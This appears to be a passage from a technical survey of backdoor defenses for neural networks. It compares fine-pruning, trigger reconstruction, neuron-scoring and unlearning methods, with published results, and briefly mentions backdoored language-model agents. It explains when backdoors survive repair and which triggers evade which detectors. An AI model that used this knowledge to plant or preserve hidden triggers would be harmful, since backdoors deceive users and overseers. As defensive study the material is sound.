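Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, similarly found that even without an attacker, ordinary fine-tuning on a new dataset can leave a network relying on the same misleading feature as before. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, repaired backdoored language-model agents by further training. In the example whose activations they show, the repaired agent behaves normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor are still among the ten strongest predictions read out of intermediate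 layers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that image classifiers repaired with three newer defenses regain a backdoor far more easily than a clean network acquires one. They argue that training makes a network forget a backdoor only if the new task resembles the backdoor task, and that clean data alone do not provide such a task.

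### What fine-pruning achieved in 2018

The results below are percentages. "Shared" marks the backdoors that use the same neurons as the ordinary task. The starting rates differ by about one percentage point from those Liu and colleagues reported for pruning alone.

| Network and backdoor | Measure | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | Clean accuracy | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
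| | Attack success | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face, shared | Clean accuracy | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| | Attack success | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech, ordinary | Clean accuracy | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| | Attack success | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, shared | Clean accuracy | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| | Attack success | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | Clean accuracy | 84.9 | 85.7 | 87.3 |
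| | Attack success | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, shared | Clean accuracy | 82.0 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| | Attack success | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and raised it on traffic signs. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the speech network, took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

The zero-gradient argument fits the traffic-sign results fairly well. Fine-tuning barely weakened the ordinary backdoor, which had its own neurons, but cut the shared one from 89.9% to 41.9%. The speech results do not fit, because fine-tuning left the ordinary backdoor weaker than the shared one, at 43.5% versus 52.0%.

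To compare the defenses, Liu and colleagues treated the choice as a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. For speech this gives:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary backdoor | Shared backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is the better choice in both columns, so the defender doesn't need to guess which kind of backdoor is present. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should choose the ordinary backdoor. This is true for traffic signs, where the same calculation gives the defender −0.064 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.453 against the shared one. It is not true in the speech matrix, where the shared backdoor leaves the defender worse off. For faces, all four values are 0.977 or 0.978, and pruning adds nothing to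 fine-tuning.

The 29% and 37% success rates left on traffic signs are for an untargeted attack, where every wrong answer counts, and are measured relative to clean accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 87.3%, a success rate of 28.8% means that the repaired network classified about 62% of the triggered signs correctly, up from less than 1% before the repair. Liu and colleagues say the remaining rate looks high partly because an untargeted attacker has an easier task.

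A sticker can also cause errors by covering part of a sign, but in Gu and colleagues' Swedish-sign experiment this effect was only about 3% on the same measure, so some of the backdoor most likely survived.

### The face backdoor that should have survived

Fine-tuning alone lowered the ordinary face backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. Some neurons in this network had been, on average, clearly active with the sunglasses and barely active without them. If clean training can't change such neurons, the backdoor should have survived.

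One possible reason is that some clean inputs may still activate a "barely active" neuron, even though its average activation is near zero. A single such input is enough to give the neuron a gradient.

A backdoor can also fail while its own neurons stay unchanged. In the toy network, fine-tuning can't alter $h_3$, but it strengthens $h_1$, because a larger score on class A lowers the loss. If the contribution of $h_1$ grew from 1 to more than 4, a triggered input from class A would get a positive score and be classified correctly, even with $h_3$ still firing as before. In a deeper network, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which changes the signals that reach a backdoor neuron.

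Another option is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, including weights that get no gradient from the data. In the toy network, it would slowly pull the −4 towards zero, while clean data would keep the useful weights from shrinking as far. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a comparison of backdoor attacks and defenses, includes fine-tuning with weight decay as a standalone defense.

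Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the gradients when fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier backdoored with a blended trigger. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data lowered the attack success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They sorted the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by trigger-activated change and compared their gradients in the first batch of training. The gradients were very small for all the neurons, with no clear difference between those most and least affected by the trigger. If the zero-gradient argument explained the failure, the gradients should have been near zero only for the most affected neurons.

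Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network already fits the clean data so well that there is little left to correct. This agrees with the formulas for the toy network, in which every gradient contains the factor $\ell'(z)$. When the network is confident and right, this factor is close to zero, and no neuron changes much, whatever its activation. The measurement covers only one attack, one layer and one batch, but it directly measures what Liu and colleagues had inferred from activations, and it suggests a different cause.

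A more general account comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They consider all the weights at once instead of the gradients of single neurons. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights after the network has learned the backdoor and $\theta_c$ the weights after further training on the clean task. For a triggered input $x_b$, and as long as the change is small,

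$$f(x_b, \theta_c) \approx f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b)^{T} (\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

The last term is zero if the change in the weights is perpendicular to the gradient for the triggered input. The output on that input then stays the same, even if clean training has changed every neuron in the network.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poisoning for 10 epochs, then on clean data only for 100 epochs. The attack success rate was still 100% afterward. They measured an angle of about 73 degrees between the backdoor and clean gradients, and they count angles of roughly 70 degrees or more as perpendicular. But the cosine of 73 degrees is about 0.3, so clean training can still affect the backdoor somewhat. The gradients are also only partly perpendicular in the toy network, because triggered inputs from class A activate $h_1$, which clean training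 strengthens.

Their result is hard to reconcile with a figure from Zhu and colleagues, who also used BadNets on CIFAR-10 and found that fine-tuning left an attack success rate of only 1.7%. The trigger and the dataset evidently don't fully determine how well fine-tuning works.

### Learning rates and poisoning rates

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) disputed the claim that fine-tuning is not enough, and reported that its success depends heavily on the learning rate. With a small learning rate, the attack success rate on their image classifiers was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 the trigger gradually stopped working, and at 0.1 it stopped working within one epoch, though clean accuracy fell.

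To avoid that loss, they raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles. On CIFAR-10 this cut the success rate of a blended trigger from 99.8% to 8.1%. That experiment used the whole clean training set, far more data than most defenders of a finished model have. With a tenth of the data, the same schedule left the success rate at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work again in almost all cases, but clean accuracy for the blended attack fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

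These results also suggest that the zero-gradient argument is incomplete. A larger learning rate only scales the gradient, so it has no effect where the gradient is zero. Either the backdoor neurons in these classifiers got some gradient from clean data, or the rest of the network changed enough to override them.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that the success of fine-tuning also depends on the share of training samples that are poisoned. In their tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning worked well when that share was at least 10% (5% for a clean-label attack). At lower shares it mostly failed, and with 1% BadNets poisoning the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

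They also tried linear probing, which retrains only the final layer. At high poisoning rates, this brought the attack success rate below 5%. The earlier neurons that detected the trigger must still have been there, since linear probing doesn't change them, but the final layer no longer turned their signal into the target label.

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how images are arranged in the feature space just before the final layer. With 10% poisoning, triggered images formed a cluster well apart from clean images of the target class. With 1%, the two groups overlapped, so the final layer couldn't easily separate them.

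Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning removes a separate backdoor and leaves a tangled one, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues expected. But Liu and colleagues mean separate neurons, while Min and colleagues mean separate clusters, and a network can have one without the other. A backdoor can form a well-separated cluster using neurons that also fire on clean inputs. Those neurons get gradients during fine-tuning, so on both accounts fine-tuning should remove the backdoor.

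The poisoning rate could explain the result for the face network, where 180 of the 1,283 people, about 14%, wore the trigger in the training data, but it doesn't explain the result for the traffic-sign network. Liu and colleagues added a triggered copy of every traffic-sign training image, so half of the images were poisoned, and the attack success rate was still 92.1% after fine-tuning. The comparison may be unfair because those copies had random wrong labels rather than a single target label. Several causes were probably at work in 2018, and the three networks don't provide enough information to separate them.

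Researchers have used these findings to strengthen fine-tuning. Min and colleagues replaced the final layer with random weights and retrained only the layers before it. The attack success rate was then 15.1%, averaged over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was slightly lower. *BAN* (2024), like the zero-gradient argument, starts from the observation that clean data don't activate the backdoor. It adds noise to the weights and biases, chosen to raise the loss on clean inputs, and trains the network to produce correct outputs despite the noise. In the toy network, noise that pushed the bias of $h_3$ above zero would make the neuron fire on clean inputs, and training could then reduce its weight.

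### Later tests of fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues did not claim that fine-pruning always removes a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights and may settle at a nearby solution that fits the clean data but keeps the backdoor. They suggested adding noise to the weights first, since enough noise would make this equivalent to training from scratch, but left open how much a defender would need. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that even with all the available clean samples, fine-tuning often stayed in a region where both the clean loss and the backdoor loss were low.

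Fine-pruning can fail even on a network that wasn't designed to evade it. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020), one of whom co-invented fine-pruning, trained the sunglasses backdoor again with different settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. Fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 95.97%, compared with 0% in 2018, because clean inputs also activated the new network's backdoor neurons and pruning couldn't single them out.

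According to the 2018 reasoning, fine-tuning should have worked in this case because neurons that fire on clean inputs get gradients, but it failed. The result better fits the second toy network, in which training updates the neuron without changing its response to the trigger.

Veldanda and Garg tested nine backdoored networks. If a defense succeeds when it brings the attack success rate below 20%, fine-pruning succeeded only against a clean-label attack on handwritten digits. The Post-it note attack on traffic signs still succeeded 99.69% of the time. One face network had three triggers, each with its own target label. A single pass of fine-pruning removed the sunglasses trigger completely but left attack success rates of 52% for lipstick and 82% for coloured eyebrows.

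Fine-pruning did better against the ten attacks that Zhu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 in 2023. The average attack success rate was 95.7% without a defense, 38.8% after fine-tuning and 21.7% after fine-pruning. Adding pruning to fine-tuning helped most against the blended trigger, where the success rate fell from 82.2% to 8.3%, and against a trigger hidden in the image's low frequencies, where it fell from 93.9% to 21.3%.

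Pruning before fine-tuning made the defense much less effective against two other attacks. A clean-label attack succeeded 10.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone, but 78.7% of the time after fine-pruning. For the Trojan attack, the rates were 35.5% and 67.7%. The 2018 utility matrix, in which fine-pruning always did best, doesn't extend to these cases.

Implementations of fine-pruning also differ, which makes scores hard to compare. Liu and colleagues pruned one layer until clean accuracy fell too far. In *Pick your Poison*, the defender measures channel activity in every convolutional layer, sets a fixed share of the least active channels to zero, and then fine-tunes the network.

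## Scoring neurons to find the ones that serve the trigger

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by mean activation. This ranking doesn't distinguish dead neurons from backdoor neurons, spares backdoor neurons that clean inputs activate, and ignores how strongly a neuron affects the output. Suppose two neurons both average 1.1 on clean inputs, but one adds four times its activation to the target label's score and the other adds half its activation. If both activations rise by 40%, the first neuron raises the score by 1.76 and the second by 0.22, so the score is eight times as sensitive to the first neuron even though both have the same mean activation.

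In 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, wrote down what an ideal score would measure. Let $F$ be the network, $F_{-k}$ the same network after pruning neuron $k$, and $T(x)$ an input with the trigger added. Then

$$L_{\text{bd}}(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(F(T(x)), y)\right], \qquad \alpha_k = L_{\text{bd}}(F) - L_{\text{bd}}(F_{-k}),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L_{\text{bd}}$ is high while the backdoor works, because the network then mislabels triggered inputs. If pruning a neuron lowers this loss by more than a chosen amount, it counts as a backdoor neuron.

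Computing $\alpha_k$, like computing the trigger-activated change, requires the trigger, so a defender needs a substitute. Even the ideal score can miss neurons, because it measures the effect of removing one neuron at a time. If either of two neurons can produce the trigger's effect alone, pruning just one changes almost nothing, so both score near zero.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, tried to recover the missing trigger from the network. They treat each label $t$ in turn as the possible target and look for a small change that sends clean images of every other label to $t$:

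$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big)\right] + \lambda |m|.$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where $m$ is 1, the pattern covers the image completely. The term $\lambda|m|$ keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

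A backdoor is a shortcut to its target label, so the mask for that label should be unusually small. Wang and colleagues divide the distance between each mask's size and the median by the typical distance, and suspect small masks with a value above 2. All six of their backdoored networks had a value above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. The full search took 5.2 hours for a network that recognised 1,283 faces.

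The defender then runs clean images with and without the reconstructed trigger and ranks neurons by the difference in their mean activation. This score is the trigger-activated change, computed with the reconstructed trigger instead of the real one, so it relies on the different-strength version of the separation assumption. In a network for German traffic signs, the 1% of neurons with the largest differences had an average activation of 42.9 on clean images and 304 on images with the real trigger. Fine-pruning targets neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, so it would not target these.

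Pruning starts with the neurons that have the largest gap and stops when the network no longer responds to the reconstructed trigger. The defender can therefore check directly whether pruning has worked, whereas in fine-pruning they can only monitor clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues first pruned the second-to-last layer. For the traffic signs, removing 30% of its neurons brought the attack success rate close to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. Yet the top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor when the rest were set to zero. The backdoor evidently had many redundant neurons, and a score like $\alpha_k$, which rates neurons one at a time, works badly in that case.

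The choice of layer mattered a lot. One face network had only 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer, and pruning that layer reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, the attack success rate fell below 1% in all four networks they had backdoored by poisoning. Clean accuracy dropped by less than 0.8 points, and they removed at most 8% of the neurons.

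The stopping rule fails if the reconstructed trigger activates different neurons from the real trigger. This happened with a face network backdoored by the Trojan attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructed trigger was less than a tenth the size of the original and appeared elsewhere in the image. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Training the network instead to label images correctly despite the reconstructed trigger reduced the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

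The search can also miss triggers. With nine triggers for the same label, a single run found and repaired only one, though three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. When a square trigger on the 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, its mask no longer stood out.

### Peaks instead of averages

A small trigger may affect only a few positions in a neuron's output grid. Suppose the grid has 36 positions and the trigger raises one of them from 0 to 18. The average rises by only 0.5, but the maximum rises to at least 18. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, found this kind of difference in a network for German traffic signs with a small square as its trigger. They compared three measures of activation in the last convolutional layer, and the largest value,

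$$\lVert a_k \rVert_\infty = \max_{p}\, |a_k(p)|,$$

changed most when they added the trigger. Here $a_k(p)$ is the output of neuron $k$ at position $p$.

Their rule therefore does the opposite of fine-pruning and removes the neurons with the highest peak activations. It starts with a threshold equal to the highest activation on clean images, about 32.3, and lowers it while clean accuracy stays high. At a threshold of 7, the attack success rate fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. At a threshold of 6, the success rate fell to 42.99%, but clean accuracy dropped to 91.38%.

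This method also relies on a strict form of the different-strength version, in which the backdoor neurons must have higher peaks than the neurons that recognise ordinary signs. That seems uncommon. When Zheng and colleagues tried peak-based pruning on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, six of the attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

### Distributions before the ReLU

Zheng and colleagues looked at how a neuron's values are distributed over many inputs. They used the pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU, and took the maximum over the neuron's output grid. For most neurons, the pre-activations roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the trigger hardly changes it. For a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered inputs form two separate bells. In a training set with a poisoned share $\rho$, the neuron's pre-activations $z$ then follow a mixture:

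$$z \sim (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2).$$

A defender who has the poisoned training set can find this mixture without knowing which samples are poisoned. The score is the differential entropy,

$$h(z) = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz,$$

which measures how unpredictable a continuous quantity is. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. After rescaling every neuron to a variance of 1, a neuron with unusually low entropy is one whose values don't follow a single bell curve.

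Suppose clean pre-activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trigger shifts the mean to 5. With 10% poisoning, the rescaled mixture has an entropy of about 1.1, compared with 1.4 for a Gaussian. The defender prunes a neuron if its entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below the average for its layer. Zheng and colleagues used $u = 3$ for CIFAR-10 and $u = 4$ for Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

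If the defender has only a finished model and some clean data, there is no mixture to observe. But many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values using a mean and variance recorded during training. If the training data were poisoned, these records include the poisoned samples. The defender measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on clean images and compares them with the recorded values $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$:

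$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Gaussians, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. The defender prunes neurons whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average.

In the example above, the recorded mean is 0.5 and the recorded variance is 3.25, so the divergence is 0.28. With 1% poisoning, the divergence falls to 0.012, although the neuron responds to the trigger just as strongly. The score depends on how much of the training data was poisoned as well as on how the neuron responds to the trigger. It also requires the defender to trust the recorded mean and variance, which came with the attacker's model.

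Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. No attack succeeded more than 8.9% of the time afterward, and clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. In the same tests, a clean-label attack still succeeded 99.4% of the time after fine-pruning. The version with clean data normally used 500 images, but ten were enough for three of the attacks because the method only estimates two numbers per neuron and doesn't retrain the network. On Tiny ImageNet, it nearly eliminated six attacks, but another, which uses reflections as triggers, still succeeded 23.8% of the time.

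Both scores work only if individual neurons activate at noticeably different strengths on poisoned and clean inputs, so they would miss a trigger that shifts every neuron in a layer only slightly.

These rules can also prune only a limited share of a layer. In any list of numbers, at most 10% can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the same limit applies below it. With $u = 3$, a defender can therefore remove at most 10% of a layer. This protects clean accuracy, but a backdoor spread over 30% of a layer, like the one in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign network, could survive.

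### Disturbing the weights

Instead of recording what neurons do on clean inputs, a defender can change them slightly and see what goes wrong. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply the weights and bias of every neuron by factors close to one:

$$h_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\, w_k^{T} h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi_k)\, b_k\big), \qquad |\delta_k|, |\xi_k| \le \epsilon.$$

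Here $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the output of the previous layer. They choose $\delta$ and $\xi$ to make the network as wrong as possible on clean images. At the same limit $\epsilon$, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean network, and most of their wrong answers were the target label because the disturbance had set off the backdoor without any trigger.

Wu and Wang explain this with the separate-neuron version of the assumption. A backdoor neuron is dormant on clean inputs, but changing its weights can activate it. This works only if the neuron is already close to firing. Suppose its weighted inputs add up to 0.9 and its bias is −1, for a total of −0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the total can rise to 0.9 × 1.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.66, and the neuron fires. In the three-neuron network used to explain fine-pruning, the backdoor neuron receives only its bias of −1 on clean inputs. The same disturbance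 raises this to −0.6, so the neuron stays dormant.

The method doesn't require a neuron to be dormant, because strengthening one that is already active can also push clean images towards the target label, as with the more sensitive neuron at the start of this section. In practice, the score also covers the case where poisoned and clean inputs use the same neurons at different strengths.

To decide which neurons to prune, Wu and Wang give each one a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and solve

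$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean data. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging disturbance. The outer minimisation lowers the masks of neurons that make this damage possible, while the first term keeps the undisturbed network accurate. All masks start at 1, and the two steps alternate for 2,000 rounds. The defender then prunes every neuron with a mask below 0.2, without any fine-tuning.

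This needs little data because there are few masks to learn. The test network had about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate fell below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth. Clean accuracy dropped by 1.47 percentage points on average. Fine-pruning with the same images lowered clean accuracy by 2.00 points and left attack success rates as high as 65.4%.

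The disturbance is essential. When Wu and Wang optimised the masks without it, no mask came close to zero and the attack success rate stayed high. But a more thorough search for the worst disturbance isn't always better. Against a blended trigger, one search step at $\epsilon = 0.4$ left a success rate of 0.46%, while ten steps left 31.34%. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, one step left 65.19% and ten left 0.90%. Wu and Wang suggest that a strong disturbance makes too many ordinary neurons look suspicious. Clean networks also have sensitive neurons, so sensitivity alone doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor.

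*BAN* uses the same kind of disturbance to judge a whole network. Noise alone gave results that varied widely between runs, so the method adds a mask over the features just before the final layer. Let $g(x)$ be these features and $f_L$ the final layer. The mask solves

$$\min_m\; \ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m), y\big) - \ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)), y\big) + \lambda|m|.$$

This method picks a small set of features that is enough for correct predictions, chosen so that the remaining features give wrong ones. The defender then perturbs the weights, runs clean images through the network using only the remaining features, and counts the predictions for each label. If the predictions concentrate on one label, the network probably has a backdoor that targets it. The method does not score neurons for pruning.

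Splitting the features this way assumes that some of them serve mainly the trigger, which is close to assuming that poisoned and clean inputs use different neurons. *BAN* reports that an earlier detector, BTI-DBF, relied too heavily on backdoor features that stand out clearly, and could miss a simple BadNets patch whose features do not. This was partly because BTI-DBF did not penalize the mask's size, so the mask could grow to include every feature. *BAN*'s average detection rate was 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's.

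### Reading the weights without data

A small trigger has to make a large difference to the output, so some neurons along the way must respond strongly to a small change in the image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, estimate this sensitivity directly from the weights. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, it cannot exceed

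$$\lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ are the neuron's incoming weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch its input. The product is the same for every neuron in a layer, so a defender only needs to compare the neurons' own weights. For a convolutional neuron, Zheng and colleagues arrange these weights as a matrix and calculate the most that it can stretch an input. They prune neurons more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average.

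Scoring neurons by the length of their weight vectors can find ones that the other scores miss. In the second toy network from the previous section, the neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s+4t)$ fires on half of the clean inputs, so fine-pruning would keep it. Multiplying its weights by a factor near one doesn't reveal the large weight on the trigger signal $t$ either, because $t$ is always 0 on clean inputs. But its weight vector has length $\sqrt{17}\approx 4.1$, compared with 1 for the other neuron.

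The method assumes that poisoned and clean inputs activate neurons at different strengths, and it uses a sensitivity bound computed from the weights as a proxy for the change the trigger causes. Zheng and colleagues compared this bound with the measured change in a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, and most of the neurons that changed the most had unusually high sensitivity. However, the bound describes the worst possible input, so a neuron can score high because it is sensitive to a pattern unrelated to the trigger.

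In the paper's tests, pruning reduced the average success rate of seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-pruning left the average success rate at 39.29% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.21 points. The paper reports identical figures for two rival defenses on three attacks, which looks like a copying error, so its comparison with those two is less reliable.

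A defender without clean images can't tune $u$ or tell whether pruning has ruined the network. Values of $u$ between 3 and 4 worked for most networks, but the best value for VGG-16, an older design, was about 9, which did not work on the others.

### Unlearning the clean task

Two more recent methods make the network forget its ordinary task on purpose. Both start from a backdoored network with weights $\theta$ and raise its loss on the clean data $D_c$:

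$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\left[\ell(f(x;\theta), y)\right].$$

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) follows unlearning with a recovery step, which learns a mask value for each neuron to restore clean accuracy. In a ResNet-18 example, unlearning greatly weakened an image's clean features but left the backdoor feature almost unchanged. During recovery, the masks of clean neurons rose again. The backdoor neurons helped make up for the weakened clean ones, and the backdoor neurons' masks fell close to zero. The defender then prunes the neurons with low masks. This method relies on the separate-neuron version, since clean data must mainly affect the clean neurons.

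In 2024, Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, drew a nearly opposite conclusion from the same first step. They add up how much each neuron's weights change during unlearning:

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \left|\theta^{\text{unlearned}}_{k,i} - \theta^{\text{backdoored}}_{k,i}\right|.$$

They then compared the changes from clean unlearning with those from unlearning triggered images. The same neurons tended to change most in both cases, so they treat the neurons that clean unlearning changes most as the likely backdoor neurons. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, by contrast, predicts that clean unlearning will leave the backdoor largely intact.

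Each approach fits one kind of backdoor. A neuron that is completely dormant on clean inputs gets no gradient from unlearning or fine-tuning, so Lin and colleagues' score ranks it last. If clean inputs also activate the neuron, unlearning does change it. Lin and colleagues measured this different-strength version in the last convolutional layer, where neurons that changed a lot tended to be active on both clean and triggered images, but more strongly on the triggered ones.

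Such neurons also help process clean inputs, so removing them entirely lowers clean accuracy. When Lin and colleagues zeroed enough whole neurons to bring a BadNets backdoor's attack success rate close to 0%, clean accuracy was 69.5%. When they zeroed only the most-changed weights within the selected neurons, it was 80.9%. By default, they select the 15% of neurons with the highest scores and zero 70% of the weights in that group.

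Fine-tuning then restores most of the lost accuracy, but can also bring back part of the backdoor. For this reason they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2,$$

which discourages large gradients, because neurons in their backdoored networks had larger gradients than neurons in a clean one. Against four attacks, ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate from about zero to between 1.7% and 7.6%. With the penalty it rose to between 1.4% and 2.6%. The whole defense uses 5% of the training set as clean data. It worked less well when only 1% of the training data were poisoned, possibly because the backdoor neurons then change less during unlearning.

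Lin and colleagues checked the ranking by counting how many of the neurons chosen by each score were also among those with the largest trigger-activated change. Their score had the largest overlap at every share of neurons they tried, ahead of mean activation, the Lipschitz score and the masks from Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

### How the scores compare

Each of these methods did well in the paper that introduced it, but those papers used different networks, attacks and amounts of data. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on equal terms, using attack and defense settings from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. They were also testing their own method, so the ranking isn't independent, and the results for the older methods are more informative than the result for theirs.

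The table shows attack success rates in percent for CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning and a defender who has 2,500 clean images. SSBA and the input-aware attack use a different trigger for each image, LF hides a pattern in the low frequencies, SIG is a clean-label attack with a wave pattern, and WaNet slightly warps the image. Lin and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as a retraining method, so its column probably doesn't measure the pruning rule.

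| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitz Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 57.1 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 77.5 | 25.0 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 99.7 | 79.7 | 2.6 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| LF | 99.3 | 99.0 | 1.4 | 55.0 | 99.2 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
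| SIG | 98.3 | 26.2 | 98.3 | 36.4 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 |
| SSBA | 97.9 | 83.5 | 0.6 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 17.9 | 1.7 |
| Trojan | 100.0 | 71.2 | 8.2 | 46.3 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 97.3 | 54.7 | 27.2 | 36.5 | 78.0 | 29.3 | 2.2 |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.3 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 91.7 |

None of the older methods in the table removed the blended-trigger backdoor. Neural Cleanse changed neither the attack success rate nor the clean accuracy for the blended and SIG attacks, most likely because it failed to detect a backdoor. Plain fine-tuning, which needs no neuron score, left an average attack success rate of 34.8% with a clean accuracy of 92.1%. This was slightly better than Adversarial Neuron Pruning and much better than fine-pruning.

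The blended attack also shows how much results for the same defense can differ between papers. These are its success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defense:

| Defense | Tests by Wu and Wang | Tests by Zheng and colleagues (Lipschitz paper) | Tests by Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 65.4 | 3.2 | 99.3 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.5 | 5.0 | 84.9 |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | not tested | 1.9 | 99.7 |

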